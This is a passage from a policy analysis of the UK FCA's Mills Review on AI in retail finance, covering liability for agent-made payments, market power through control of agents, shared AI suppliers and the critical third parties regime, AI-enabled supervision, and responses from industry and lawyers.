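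Two industries are developing separate identity standards, one for payments and one for companies' internal systems, and these standards do not work together. A customer who wants to withdraw an agent's authority may have to do so on each platform separately.

A gap in one block can make the others much less useful. If a bank cannot tell who would pay for an agent's mistake, it will sensibly ask the customer to confirm every step, however good the agent's data and identity checks are, and the agent will do little more than fill in forms.

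Payments are the most advanced of the six. Mastercard and Visa are running pilots, and the payment company Stripe has developed a protocol with OpenAI for purchases made by agents. In China, Alipay's system processed 120 million agent-initiated transactions in one week of February 2026. That is good evidence that agents can make payments on a large scale, but little evidence of whether they can choose a pension.

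### An agent moves £20,000

Suppose a saver has £20,000 in an easy-access account and tells an agent to keep it at the best rate. The agent moves the money to a one-year fixed-rate account that pays half a percentage point more, or £100 over the year. Three months later the saver needs the money to pay a builder, but the new bank will not release it early. Borrowing £20,000 at 9% for the remaining nine months would cost about £1,350.

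The saver agreed to a move for a better rate, but it is unclear whether they agreed to lock the money away. A bank must normally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise, but the old bank would reply that the saver had authorised the agent. The saver would have a better argument if they had restricted the agent to easy-access accounts and it had gone outside that limit, but the old bank had no standard way of seeing the limit. The rules on reimbursing victims of payment scams would not help, because nobody committed fraud.

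It is also unclear how the Consumer Duty's requirement on consumer understanding applies to the new bank if only software read the warning about withdrawals. Mills suggests that firms may have to make product information clear to AI systems as well as to people.

He describes five interfaces through which the saver might have used an agent, and names a "possible liability holder" for each. He does not consider whether the Financial Ombudsman Service could hear the complaint, so the answers in the last column below are inferred from its general remit, which covers the regulated business of financial firms, payment services and activities connected with them.

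| Interface | Evidence of consent | Who might be liable, according to Mills | Could the Ombudsman hear the complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant in the phone's operating system | Settings on the phone, and perhaps a fingerprint or face check | Mainly the financial provider, though the phone company may share liability | Against the banks, yes. Against the phone company, doubtful |
| General-purpose AI app | Permissions in the app and a link to the bank account | The financial provider, with the AI company liable for its own part as intermediary | Against the banks, yes. Against the AI company, probably only if it provides a regulated service, such as starting payments |
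| Bank's own app | An instruction that the bank holds | The bank | Yes |
| Customer's own agent | Instructions that the banks may never see | The customer for the choice of provider, and the provider for carrying out the transaction | Against the banks, yes, but probably nobody is answerable for the choice |
| Comparison service | A mandate that the service holds | The service for the choice, and the provider for carrying out the transaction | Probably, if the service is authorised and its work on savings is closely enough connected with its regulated business |

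A saver who can complain may still lose, because with a phone assistant or an AI app, the Ombudsman could find that both banks had carried out a valid instruction. Mills's suggestion that the financial provider would be mainly liable under the phone model is therefore doubtful in this case, since the assistant made the mistake. Whether the company behind an agent needs authorisation affects whether the saver can complain about the agent's choice. If an AI company leaves the payment to an authorised partner, the saver may be able to complain only about the partner, which carried out the instruction it was given.

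The saver has the clearest route to redress if the agent is in a bank's app. The bank has the saver's instruction, owes them the Consumer Duty, and may be able to see from the account that a large bill is coming. The saver is worst off using their own agent. If they gave it their password, the bank might argue that they had failed to keep their login details safe.

Banks are not well prepared for outside agents either. The consultancy Baringa's *The Mills Review and agentic finance* points out that firms have designed their AI controls for the models they deploy themselves. A bank did not build a customer's agent and cannot fully inspect it, but the bank may still be held responsible for what happens.

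The Mills Review treats repeated confirmation as an obstacle to agentic finance, and for routine transfers it is one. In this case, a single warning that the money would be locked away for a year would probably have prevented the loss. A sensible framework would let agents make easily reversible moves on their own and require confirmation for those that are hard to undo.

### Why control of the interface brings market power

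People who ask an agent to find an account may never see the alternatives. Whoever controls the agent can influence which banks it considers, how it ranks them and which one it uses by default. Mills expects this control to become a major source of market power.

Paid placement is the obvious way to bias an agent's comparison, but the comparison can also mislead when nobody pays. Suppose 40 banks offer suitable savings accounts and an agent can connect to nine of them. It could rank the nine fairly and still miss the best account on the market. The user would get a confident answer that didn't mention the other 31 banks.

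Coverage depends on how agents connect to financial firms:

- **Direct deals** between an AI company and individual firms are quick to arrange, but coverage is patchy and large firms can negotiate better terms.
- **Private gateways**, such as comparison websites and data aggregators, reach many firms at once. The gateway's owner sets the fees and the ranking.
- **Open standards** let any qualifying firm or agent connect on similar terms, though the standards may develop slowly.

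Defaults may matter more for agents than for search. Someone searching for a savings account might use a different website each time, but an agent keeps following a standing instruction until the customer cancels it. An assistant built into a phone's operating system has an advantage because it is already installed. Mills cites Apple Pay and Google Pay as examples of how quickly people adopt a service that comes with the device. Banks and insurers might then compete for a place in the assistant through exclusive partnerships or better technical links, which small specialist firms may struggle to afford.

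Customers already depend heavily on intermediaries. Insurers sell only about 30% of home policies and 20% of motor policies directly, and around 90% of first-time buyers use a mortgage broker. In these markets, AI agents would partly take over the role that existing intermediaries play. Agents could also improve competition, since an agent that searches widely would make it harder for firms to profit from customers who never switch.

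The Competition and Markets Authority may already be able to act on the phone model, because in October 2025 it designated Apple and Google for their market power in mobile platforms. It would still need to show that a requirement about financial agents fell within those designations.

### What companies have launched

The British integrations that Mills cites are fairly limited. He points to a ChatGPT app that Aviva launched in March 2026, another from MoneySuperMarket, and a home-buying service that NatWest announced in April. These help people find or understand products but are not agents that manage money across several firms.

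American companies have gone further. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that lets users in the United States link their financial accounts to ChatGPT through the data company Plaid. The link lets ChatGPT read users' financial data, but does not by itself give it authority to move money. The investment platforms Robinhood and Public already let American customers connect their own agents, which can trade according to criteria the customer has set. Robinhood also lets customers' agents spend on a credit card.

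British banks were preparing agents before the Review. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that these banks were ahead of European rivals in trialling agents for customer-facing work, partly because the FCA offered firms ways to test them. NatWest's trial was fairly narrow, using the technology to investigate complaints and analyse cases.

Since July, attention has turned to personal agents that can act across many parts of someone's life. Loosemore (2026) gives Meta's Muse as an example in *Latest Agentic Score* and writes that all the big technology companies have launched such agents in the UK or are about to. Albu reports that the FCA is talking to companies that want to offer them to British consumers. Neither describes an agent that already moves people's savings between UK banks.

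### Deposits that move by themselves

If agents did move savings freely, banks would lose some of their cheapest funding. Banks can pay low rates on many accounts because customers do not get round to moving their money, but an agent could move it for them. A bank that paid 1.5% on £10bn of savings, and had to pay 4% to keep them, would spend an extra £250m a year. Mills notes that banks might recover such costs by charging more for loans. He asks regulators to give particular attention to mutuals and credit unions, some of which depend heavily on deposits to fund their lending.

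Some of the people Mills consulted had a more serious fear, that deposits would move so quickly that the banking system became fragile. This is speculative. Mills says continuous movement of money could "in theory" change savings and insurance markets, but he does not estimate how much money might move or how likely instability is. Agents would first need the authority to pay without fresh approval, access to many banks and a large number of users, but only one in five adults in Yonder's survey said they would use an AI that acts by itself within preset instructions or goals.

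Rapid withdrawals are also possible without agents. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42bn in one day because they feared it would fail. An agent that looks only for the best rate is less dangerous to a bank than a frightened customer, since the bank can keep the money by paying more. Banks could also offer better rates to savers who accept a notice period. Agents would be more dangerous if they reacted to bad news about a bank by moving all their customers' money at once.

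According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Bank of England has raised the possibility of a regulatory framework for autonomous agents and of "kill switches" that would stop them in an emergency to protect markets from system-wide harm. A switch that stopped agents from moving deposits would need careful limits, because it could also prevent people from paying their bills.

### A trusted framework for agents

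The Review's fifth recommendation is that the FCA consider leading work on a trusted framework for agents in financial services. Mills wants minimum conditions for any agent that acts for a consumer: a valid instruction, a link to the consumer's identity, and a mandate that sets out what the agent may do, its limits, and how the consumer can revoke the mandate. Firms would have to keep evidence of what agents did and intervene when an agent exceeded its limits. He wants the framework to build on existing rules rather than create a new regime.

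He gives four options:

1. **A trusted agent protocol.** Firms would have to follow a common set of requirements when they build agents.
2. **Standards within Open Finance.** An industry committee, with input from regulators, would write standards for agents that use open finance data and take related actions.
3. **International principles.** The FCA would work with global standard-setters, possibly alongside its work at home.
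4. **A protocol for the whole economy.** The FCA would work with other regulators, perhaps through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Mills calls this bolder, and accepts that it may exceed the FCA's powers or capacity.

He recommends the second option, but concludes that the first is also viable and that the FCA could pursue both. Open Finance already has a roadmap, its standards could reach many markets, and it would extend policy beyond payments.

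It could also give the FCA some influence over AI providers outside the regulatory perimeter. If banks released live data only to agents that met the standard, providers would have a strong commercial reason to comply. Customers could weaken that incentive by uploading statements or sharing passwords, but an agent that relied on those methods would be less convenient and probably less reliable.

The main drawback is time, as Mills acknowledges. The FCA published its vision for open finance on 14 April 2026. FF News reports that the FCA will work with the Treasury on options for a regulatory framework by the end of 2027, and turning those options into rules would take longer. Agents for savings and insurance could be common by then.

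It might be better to start with a short protocol on identity and mandates, then build it into Open Finance as that develops. The old bank in the savings example could then have checked whether the saver had allowed fixed-rate accounts. Neither option would settle who pays when an agent makes a bad choice within its limits, so the FCA would also have to clarify liability.

### Progress since July

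The FCA was already interested in the subject in April, when Rusu's *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation* (2026) argued that agentic commerce would demand a fundamentally new approach and that Open Finance would provide the foundations of a more intelligent financial system. Rusu went further in a speech on 19 October. According to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026), the FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. This is close to what Mills recommended, and a firmer commitment than the FCA has made on the perimeter review.

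The four regulators in the DRCF followed with a joint statement on 30 October. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together. On 16 November the regulators wrote to ministers, including the Chancellor, about what they expect of firms that bring these agents to market. Loosemore quotes their complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

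The FCA published its own expectations on 24 November. According to Albu, it told companies that some agents may need authorisation at launch and that others may come within regulation as they develop. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) says technology companies could be affected as their products become able to arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or make investment decisions. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits and has given firms examples of good and poor practice. Clear limits would help the saver with £20,000 only if the saver or the agent's provider had excluded accounts that lock the money away.

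The government has made less visible progress. Mills wrote in July that the government had recently included agentic payments among its measures for growth, and the Treasury's work on open finance continues. But Loosemore, who writes about digital government, complained in November that nobody senior had published a position on how agents may use public services. The lack of a position affects finance too, because Mills considers digital identity essential to agentic finance but outside the FCA's remit.

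Payment companies have moved ahead without a common framework. Mills warns that, unless there is one, the rules of each card scheme or platform will determine who is liable when an agent makes a mistake.

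## Shared AI suppliers and risks no single firm can see

So far, regulating an AI provider directly has meant regulating what its product tells the public or does for them. But an AI provider can also supply financial firms. If hundreds of banks, insurers and advisers run parts of their business on the same few models, a fault at one provider can affect millions of customers who have never opened its app. Regulators might therefore want to supervise the provider to protect the firms that depend on it, even if it never gives anyone financial advice.

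UK financial firms already rely heavily on outside suppliers for AI. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its 53% figure from the latest survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. High-materiality systems are those that matter most to a firm's business. Firms told Mills that they depend on a core group of American models and a handful of hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. The 53% covers all outside suppliers together, so it doesn't show how many firms would be in trouble if a particular one failed.

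### Three kinds of shared risk

The simplest risk is that one failure hits many firms at once. In October 2025 a cloud infrastructure outage affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. A failure at a widely used AI provider could do the same, even without a complete outage. Mills also mentions security breaches and declining model performance.

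Firms that use the same model may also make the same mistake. Suppose five lenders share a model, and an update makes it treat irregular earnings as a sign that someone cannot repay. All five would then refuse a self-employed applicant whom one of them might have accepted if they used different models. Mills warns that firms could in effect withdraw from a group of customers together. In investment markets, tools built on one model might all recommend selling at once and make a fall in prices worse. He gives no example of this happening. The problem is also not entirely new, since lenders have long relied on the same few credit reference agencies.

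Regulators may also be unable to see how many firms depend on the same model. A bank might buy fraud detection software from one company and an insurer might buy claims software from another, with both products built on the same model. The two firms' records would name different suppliers, so a regulator that combined the records would miss the shared model.

Gradual changes are hard to see for a similar reason. Suppose 40 lenders each normally find ten wrong decisions a month, and an update to a shared model raises this to 12. Two extra errors are well within the usual monthly variation, so no lender has much reason to investigate. Only someone with all the lenders' figures could see that the total had risen from 400 to 480, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

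### Strain at the lowest level of autonomy

The operational resilience rules require firms to identify their important services, decide how long a disruption to each could last before causing intolerable harm, and test whether they can stay within that limit. Mills assesses these rules at each level of his autonomy spectrum.

| Human's role | Mills's assessment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Increasing complexity | Firms already depend on a few providers, though their own controls still work |
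| Collaborator | Increasing complexity | More firms rely on similar infrastructure, but each can still identify most of its dependencies |
| Consultant | Increasing complexity | Shared models doing similar tasks may go wrong together, and a firm's own precautions may not be enough |
| Approver | Pressure point | Common points of failure are likely, and a disruption may hit several firms at once |
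| Observer | Potential system-level failure mode | Problems are likely to spread quickly, and a coordinated response may be too slow |

Of the five sets of rules he assesses this way, this is the only one he does not consider fully effective even at the operator level. That qualifies his general finding that existing tools work well at the first three levels.

The early strain makes sense, because the number of firms that share a supplier has little to do with how autonomous the AI is. If 200 firms use one model to summarise phone calls, an outage affects all 200, even though the model makes no decisions. Autonomy has more effect on how much damage the outage does. Call-centre staff can take notes by hand for a day, but a lender whose AI makes every lending decision may no longer employ enough underwriters to take over.

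### How the critical third parties regime works

The resilience rules require each firm to plan for the failure of its suppliers, but a small insurer cannot make Microsoft change its systems. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 therefore gave regulators powers over the most important suppliers themselves. The process has five steps:

1. **Recommendation.** The FCA, the Bank of England or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) normally recommends a supplier to the Treasury. Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* notes that the Treasury can also act without a recommendation.
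2. **Legal test.** The Treasury must conclude that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* calls this test narrow.
3. **Representations.** The Treasury writes to the supplier, which has three months to make its case. The Treasury then has up to three more months to decide, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*.
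4. **Designation.** The Treasury makes regulations that name the supplier, and tells it which of its services are subject to the more detailed rules.
5. **Oversight.** The three regulators jointly supervise the resilience of those services.

A designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles for authorised firms. It must manage risks to its critical services and communicate openly with regulators and customers during a major incident. The regulators can set and enforce rules, demand information and investigate (HM Treasury, 2024).

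Designation as a critical third party is not authorisation, and oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The regulators could step in if a designated provider's model failed and several banks' call centres stopped working. They could not act under this regime if the same model told someone at home the wrong ISA allowance, because the provider would not be serving a financial firm and its service would be working normally.

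The regime does little to help even when a bank's own assistant gives the wrong answer. A single error would not count as a failure of the supplier's service, though a fault that persisted across many banks might.

### The designations so far

The first designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026, a week after Mills published his report. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply services such as investment software, market data and payment technology. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the government expects the total, now nine, to stay small. The EU had already designated 19 suppliers under its similar regime, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, when the first British designations were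 made, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the British list. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models through their cloud businesses, and many firms use other developers' models through a cloud platform. Oversight of the platform should help if a platform failure makes the models unavailable. This oversight probably does not cover a fault that a separate developer introduces into its own model, and the FCA's announcement does not mention AI models.

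The Treasury has so far acted on the Treasury Committee's call to designate cloud providers, but not on its call to designate AI providers. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that the Committee welcomed the first four designations and said the government might later need to consider specific AI firms.

Leaving AI developers out may be right for now. Firms have rated most of their AI uses as low-impact, and very few let agents act with much autonomy, so losing one model for a day might be expensive without threatening the financial system. That could change quickly as firms move important work onto AI, and regulators would need to know which models firms were using.

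### Whether to widen the powers

Mills recommends that the FCA consider asking the government to strengthen its powers under this regime, which he describes as "currently restricted to systemic issues". He does not say what the stronger powers would be. They could cover suppliers whose failure would hurt many customers without endangering the whole system, or the quality of a supplier's output as well as its resilience.

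The first kind of power could fill a gap. If 30 small lenders used a model that wrongly refused loans to 20,000 people, the harm to applicants would be serious but would not threaten financial stability, so the supplier would not meet the legal test. The FCA could take action against each lender, but it could not use this regime to order the supplier to correct the model.

The main argument against new powers is that regulators have hardly used the existing ones. They had not begun to supervise any supplier when Mills made his recommendation, so nobody could yet show where the regime fell short. Mills also accepts that the regime is technology-neutral, so the Treasury could designate an AI provider today if its failure would be serious enough.

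Wider powers could also make firms less careful. Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) quotes the minister, Rachel Blake, as writing that designation implies no judgement on a supplier's quality and does not reduce firms' own responsibilities. Her position would be much harder to maintain if regulators checked the quality of a model's answers, because firms would treat a supervised model as an approved one.

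A wider remit would also not ensure that regulators could control a foreign company. The EU's list includes some companies' EU subsidiaries, but *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. Britain's first four designations name European or British companies in each group rather than the American parent, although the November list includes two American entities. The regulators are also asking for views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Suppliers may pass their share of that cost on to financial firms.

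A more modest change would be to give the FCA the power to obtain information from AI suppliers that fall below the threshold for designation. The FCA could then find out which models firms' software uses, and would have better evidence for deciding whether it needed stronger powers.

### Fraud and cyber-attacks

Criminals also put pressure on the links between firms. Mills expects AI to speed up familiar kinds of fraud more than it creates new ones. Cloned voices, fake documents and invented identities make scams cheaper to produce and harder to recognise, and criminals can test many versions to find which works best. His chapter does not estimate how much British fraud already involves AI, so it is better evidence that AI will speed up fraud than of the scale of the problem.

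A scam might start with a friendly message on social media, continue with a phone call in a cloned voice and end with a bank transfer. The platform, the phone company and the bank would each see only part of it. Respondents told Mills that organisations share intelligence slowly and inconsistently, struggle to recognise new kinds of fraud, and often respond too late. He suggests that organisations agree on a minimum set of warning signs and record them in the same way. They would also need clear legal permission to share this information. The government's call for evidence in March 2026 described the present arrangements as a "complex patchwork".

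Uncertainty about regulation may also be slowing the use of AI to detect fraud. Some respondents were unsure how the FCA would treat firms that use it, and Mills thinks this may lead to uneven adoption. A bank has to weigh faster detection against the risk of blocking honest customers' payments. Mills wants firms to be able to show that their AI controls improve detection, and to keep meaningful human control over decisions that could treat customers unfairly.

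The Review's main example for cyber-attacks is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in software. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to selected organisations, which could use the model to secure their systems under a programme called Project Glasswing. Mills cites tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models. The tests showed that Mythos could exploit poorly protected systems, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but a less certain practical gain in finding them.

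Mills considers it reasonable to assume that such capabilities will be widely available by 2030. That was already too cautious when he published it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June 2026, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Firms therefore have much less time to fix old weaknesses than the 2030 date suggests.

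Mills does not propose new cyber-security rules for AI. He argues that it mostly exposes weaknesses firms should have fixed anyway, and that firms need to decide which defensive actions to automate and which require a person's approval. But Mythos raises two problems that good security at individual firms cannot solve.

Mills reports that only the very largest established firms could get the model and afford to test their systems with it. A private company decided who could have early access. A small building society may face the same attackers without the same means of finding flaws in its systems. Mills thinks Project Glasswing shows that financial authorities may have scope to talk more closely to AI providers. They could use those talks to ask for access for smaller firms, or for the software suppliers that many small firms share.

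An attack on a widely used AI provider could also affect many financial institutions, according to the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies. A bank with sound defences of its own could still lose the service its staff depend on.

### Coordination and a joint incident plan

Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, so responsibility for such an attack would be spread across several authorities. In his second recommendation, Mills asks the FCA to consider strengthening coordination in three areas:

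- **Risks centred on financial services.** The FCA would continue to work with the Bank of England and the PRA, and would examine complaints and consumer harm with bodies such as the Financial Ombudsman Service.
- **Fraud, financial crime and cyber-attacks.** The FCA would share warnings earlier with other agencies and industry, and build a closer relationship with AISI so that it hears about new model capabilities.
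- **Consumer, data and competition problems that cross sectors.** The FCA would work mainly through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum.

Mills also wants deeper work with international bodies, since most of the important AI suppliers serve many countries. Much of this would extend the FCA's existing work. He recognises the danger of too many overlapping forums and suggests that the authorities look for ways to combine agendas and activities.

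Mills's most specific proposal is a joint plan for AI incidents that affect many firms or authorities. The plan would set out when to escalate a problem, who is responsible for what, and how to communicate. The authorities would rehearse it with British and foreign partners. They already have a general framework for responding to major operational disruptions, and Mills accepts that it can apply to any technology.

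An AI incident can take longer to notice than a cloud outage, which is obvious within minutes, because the service may appear to be working. If an update makes a lending model unfair, the first evidence may be a slow rise in complaints. The plan would have to specify how much evidence is enough to declare an incident and who can ask the supplier to restore the previous version.

The answer to that last question depends partly on whether the Treasury has designated the developer as a critical third party. If it hasn't, regulators lack the formal powers that come with designation and may have to rely on persuasion or on the developer's contracts with firms. A rehearsal would be a cheap way to find out whether persuasion is enough, and would give better evidence about the need for new powers than the Review does.

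### An AI-enabled supervisor

To notice such an incident early, the FCA would need to compare information from many firms. Mills's sixth recommendation is that the FCA consider building what he calls an agentic supervisory model. At present, supervision often relies on reports that firms send in and staff read later. Under the proposed model, AI agents would sort firms' submissions, check the evidence against the FCA's expectations, keep a log of problems and draft requests for more information.

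Other tools would monitor the whole market. They could search trading data for signs of market abuse, compare complaints and prices between firms, spot misleading promotions, and detect when many firms depend on the same model. In the example of the 40 lenders, a tool that collected monthly error figures could alert a supervisor to the rise from 400 to 480. The supervisor would still have to find out whether the shared model had caused it.

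Mills would let the AI prepare an action for a human to approve, but not take supervisory action by itself. For instance, an agent could draft a letter asking a lender to explain its refusals, and a supervisor would decide whether to send it. He also says the FCA's own AI must meet the standards the FCA sets for firms, including explainability, audit records and human oversight.

This limit leaves the software with a lot of influence. If an agent reviews 10,000 warning signs and passes on 50, staff see only those 50 and the other 9,950 wait. The FCA would need staff to regularly check a sample of the cases the agent did not pass on, or it would learn about missed problems only after customers had been harmed.

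False alarms could be just as troublesome. If 1% of the FCA's 40,000 or so firms had a serious problem, and a tool caught 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, it would flag 360 firms correctly and 1,980 wrongly, so fewer than one alert in six would be genuine. Supervisors might start to ignore the alerts, or send pointless questions to nearly 2,000 firms. Mills partly addresses this by asking the FCA to set its thresholds carefully, so that closer monitoring does not discourage firms from taking reasonable risks.

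The tools would also depend on timely data in a consistent form. If one lender counts a corrected loan decision as an error and another does not, comparing their error totals could be misleading. Mills recommends a detailed study of the data needed before the FCA commits to widespread communication between its agents and firms' agents. He leaves open whether all the data must be machine-readable or whether the FCA should proceed case by case.

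Small firms may find it difficult to supply such data. Mills suggests simpler interfaces, longer transition periods and other ways for them to take part, and he expects continuous reporting to reduce one-off requests. His answer is reasonable on cost, but if large firms join first, the FCA will know least about the firms with the fewest technical staff, many of which may buy the same software. The FCA could collect some of the data from the software suppliers instead, provided it had the power or the firms agreed.

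The Mills Review does not discuss the risk that the FCA might depend on the suppliers it is trying to monitor. If the FCA built its tools on the same model as the lenders, one outage could stop both the lending and the monitoring, and the FCA's model might miss errors that it also tends to make. The FCA could reduce this risk by checking important results with a different provider's model, and by keeping enough trained staff to supervise firms when neither model is available.

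## How industry, advisers and others responded

Most people who commented on the Review when it came out said little about shared suppliers or the FCA's own use of AI. They were more interested in financial advice and who will keep customers once people start asking AI about money. Nearly all of them work for regulated firms or for companies that sell services to those firms. The AI providers whose position Mills wants the FCA to study have hardly taken part.

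### The welcome from investment firms

Wealth managers and advice firms welcomed the Review mainly because AI could make advice cheaper to provide. Investment Week's *FCA’s AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026) reports that business leaders particularly liked the parts on cutting the cost of advice and offering other kinds of guidance. Sanders (2026), in *‘An essential guiding light for firms’*, also found that the Review was broadly welcomed, although some experts warned that regulators and firms would have to coordinate.

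The Investment Association is the trade body for fund managers, and its 250 members manage £10 trillion. In its *IA comment on The Mills Review* (2026), John Allan said that rules on disclosure and fairness would have to work throughout "AI-driven journeys" as well as on firms' own web pages. A fund manager controls where a risk warning appears on its website, but an investor who reads a chatbot's summary of the fund may never see the warning. Allan did not say who should be responsible if that happens.

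IFA Magazine's *Industry reacts as FCA publishes Mills Review into impact of AI* includes statements from Fidelity International, Quilter and Moneybox, each of which drew a conclusion that suited its business. Marianna Hunt of Fidelity warned that online information varies widely in quality. She argued that financial institutions should therefore be free to do more for consumers, for example through targeted support, but did not ask for new rules on chatbots.

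Sam Christopher of Quilter cited the company's survey of more than 2,000 adults, in which nearly half said they would trust AI more if a regulated provider guaranteed its accuracy. Quilter is a regulated provider, so the finding suits its business interests. Even if the facts were guaranteed to be accurate, a recommended fund might still not suit the customer.

Brian Byrnes of Moneybox, a savings and investment app, went furthest, saying that AI which influences financial decisions or gives guidance should meet "the same high standards and consumer protections" as regulated providers. Taken literally, this would treat AI more strictly than other sources of guidance, because giving guidance doesn't require authorisation. Byrnes would have to explain why a chatbot needs stricter rules than a website that gives the same guidance.

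Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, the trade body for wealth managers and advisers, told International Adviser that the regulatory perimeter should evolve while keeping a level playing field for regulated firms. Sophie Legrand-Green of the Investing and Saving Alliance, another trade body, wanted companies to test AI tools for problems such as bias and poor comprehension before people come to depend on them, according to *AI could 'reduce reliance on intermediaries', FCA report admits* (Jones, 2026). Her proposal is demanding, but it comes too late for ChatGPT, and she addressed it to the financial services industry, which does not build the general-purpose models.

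Greg Davies of Oxford Risk was more sceptical about AI itself. He told International Adviser that giving everyone a "plausible-sounding chatbot" would not close the advice gap, and that AI has to be based on a real understanding of the client. Oxford Risk sells behavioural tools to wealth managers, so he has a commercial reason to say this, but his point fits the evidence that models give very different advice when a client changes one answer about risk.

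### Advisers and mortgage brokers

Financial advisers seem to have been less comfortable. Stuart Breyer, who runs the investment and pensions network mallowstreet, reports in *The Mills Review is a growth memo for advisers, not a threat* that the main reaction among those he speaks to was unease. He thinks they have misread the report, and sees the large majority of adults who take no regulated advice as the profession's best case for growth in years. However, any of those adults who want help can already ask a chatbot for free.

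Some advisers think the FCA has been slow. Andrew Goodwin, chief executive of the advice firm Truly Independent, called the Review "tangible evidence of the FCA playing catch-up" in *As the regulator plays catch-up, should advisers race towards AI's cutting edge?* (2026). His firm has to follow rules that don't apply to ChatGPT. His criticism is fair for general-purpose models, since millions of people were using them for money questions before Mills proposed a study. It is less fair for regulated firms' use of AI, because the FCA had already worked with them on it.

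Advisers resented unregulated competition before the Review. mallowstreet's *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers* mentions their earlier warnings that AI tools may be giving unregulated advice with no consequences for the companies behind them.

Chris Davies of Model Office, which sells compliance technology, was more concerned with what regulated firms do themselves. He attended the launch and wrote a week later that firms could no longer treat governance as an afterthought. Model Office might well gain customers if firms agree, but the FCA's findings in October support him.

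Mortgage brokers have a more direct reason to worry. Mills writes that AI could reduce reliance on traditional intermediaries, although he expects intermediation to "evolve rather than disappear". Brokers and wealth managers told him that people would still want human help, and FCA research found that customers trust AI more when a mistake would matter less. That should favour brokers, since a mortgage is usually a person's largest debt.

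Karl Griffin, chief executive of the technology company JammJar, was less sure. Jones quotes him as saying that the most important question in the Review is who will control the client relationship by 2030. The candidates Mills names are established firms, big technology companies, AI intermediaries and the consumer's own agent, and Griffin concluded that "advisers aren't guaranteed a seat at that table". He recommends that advisers build AI into their own firms. In *AI can answer the advice gap*, Tuahene (2026) reports that Stuart Cheetham of the mortgage technology company MQube thinks brokers will remain indispensable and wants AI to take over their paperwork.

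Both men run companies that could gain if brokers bought more technology. Faster paperwork would help a broker serve existing clients, but it would not bring back someone whose phone assistant had already chosen a lender. The authorisation requirement for mortgage advice may protect brokers better than technology would, so they have a lot to lose if the FCA continues to treat general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit.

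### What lawyers told firms to do

Lawyers and consultants mostly advised firms to prepare now. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* calls the Review "a prompt to act", and the firm's Tamara Raoufi wants accountability and audit records in place from the start. A&O Shearman expects the FCA to ask firms about customer outcomes, senior managers' accountability and their oversight of outside models. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI driven change* (2026) lists more issues for firms that use agents, including authorisation, outsourcing, data and financial promotions. Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* predicts the Review will be among the most consequential for AI regulation in the sector.

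All of these companies sell the work they recommend, but their advice is sound because it mostly concerns existing duties. A lender, for example, would need evidence of how its AI treats borrowers even without the Mills Review.

The law firms differ more on what the FCA has decided. A&O Shearman writes in its summary that the FCA "will" review the perimeter, but correctly treats this as a recommendation in the body of the article. Slaughter and May also correctly writes that the FCA "should consider" whether the boundary is in the right place. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) accurately describes Mills's own view of the perimeter.

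Caws and Tham (2026), two lawyers at Birketts, wrote in *What the FCA's Mills review means for financial services* that the Review "confirms" that the FCA does not currently propose a standalone AI rulebook. They are right about the policy, but Rathi set it out, and a report to the Board cannot confirm it. The law firm CMS told clients that around one in five adults are open to AI making financial decisions for them. Yonder's question was narrower, so a firm that relied on this figure to plan such a service could overestimate demand.

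The difference between "will" and "should consider" hardly matters to a bank, which needs the same controls either way. But an AI provider that misses the difference might hire lawyers and gather evidence for a study the FCA has not agreed to carry out.

A&O Shearman also made one of the few explicit objections to the seven recommendations. The firm doubts that Mills made the business case for a free public AI service, given the cost and the number of other tasks he wants the FCA to take on.

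### Parliament and ministers

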